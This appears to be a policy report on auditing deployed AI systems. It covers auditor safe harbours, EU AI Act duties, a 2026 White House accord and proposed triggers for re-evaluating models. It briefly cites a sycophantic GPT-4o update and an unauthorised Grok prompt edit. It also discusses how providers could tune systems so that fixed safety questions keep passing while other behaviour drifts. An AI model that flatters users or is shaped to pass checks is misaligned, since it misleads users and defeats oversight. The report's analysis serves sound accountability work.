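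Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, auditors might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall compare the proposal to existing protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

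If a safe harbour required auditors to give notice before testing, a provider could prepare for them, so it would be better to require notice only after they have collected the answers. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude newspapers, testing firms and companies that want to check a product they pay for. A safe harbour would protect auditors from contractual penalties, but it would not oblige providers to return logprobs or raise rate limits.

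### What the rules require after deployment

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation up to date. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to new models from 2 August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to fine developers from 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties, with measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates.

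The rules are vague about which updates require disclosure or a new evaluation. According to Abraham and Bucknall, frameworks of this kind often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when either is required. Commission guidelines include a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new system prompt or safety filter requires almost no training compute, yet it can change a model's refusals more than a long training run.

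The Act also lets the Commission request access to a model, for instance through an API, to evaluate it. If the developer provides a separate route for the regulator, this creates the situation that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn about. They recommend guaranteeing auditors access to the public interface as well.

In the United States, six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes xAI. The accord is voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It calls for internal controls, outside assessments and a board committee to review them. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

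The companies agreed to the first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. As of 6 December, no deadline required the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract.

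As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also does not define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire a firm to assess controls that the firm helped design, or limit the assessment to minor risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. Krywko likewise reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

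Hired auditors could see things that outsiders cannot, such as which snapshot and filters are running. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove confidential or security-sensitive information but could not suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise it. Outside audits through ordinary accounts would check what the embedded auditors report.

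Infrequent audits can also miss short-lived problems. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. If each round of tests took a day or less, quarterly retesting would have only about a 3 per cent chance of overlapping with a three-day problem like the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Which changes should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation?

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms like "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. The last column is an assessment of who could realistically notice each kind of change.

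| Trigger | What would set it off | What the provider would have to do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full | The provider and well-equipped evaluators |
| Drift | A change in answers to a large set of prompts that exceeds a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation | Any auditor who repeats the prompts |
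| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Record and disclose it within a fixed period | Mostly the provider |

The component trigger would have covered GPT-5.2's shorter thinking time and Claude Code's length limit. It requires no measurement, but outsiders would have to trust the provider to report every change. A provider also cannot report a change it doesn't know about. xAI said the edit behind Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 was unauthorised.

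The drift trigger could catch such unreported changes if the prompts cover the affected behaviour. The component list does not include the weights, but the trigger could also catch changes to them, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Small changes can add up, as with slow drift. If the threshold for a new evaluation is 5 percentage points, four updates of 3 points each could move a score by 12 points without triggering one. The provider should therefore compare each version with the last fully evaluated one.

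Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the proposal because it would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make quiet changes. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules for reporting changes and repeating tests, although they do not claim AI poses the same risks. They also acknowledge that the triggers fit hosted APIs better than open-weight models, which other companies can modify after release.

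A more basic objection is that providers may optimise for the reference questions. If a fixed set of safety questions decides whether a system needs an expensive new evaluation, a provider has a reason to keep those answers stable while other behaviour changes. It could do this without deceiving anyone, by running the official questions before every update and adjusting the system until its answers pass. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions and giving qualified outsiders private ones, but expect this to reduce the problem, not eliminate it. A regulator could also compare the official results with audits that use other questions, and require a new evaluation when the two diverge.
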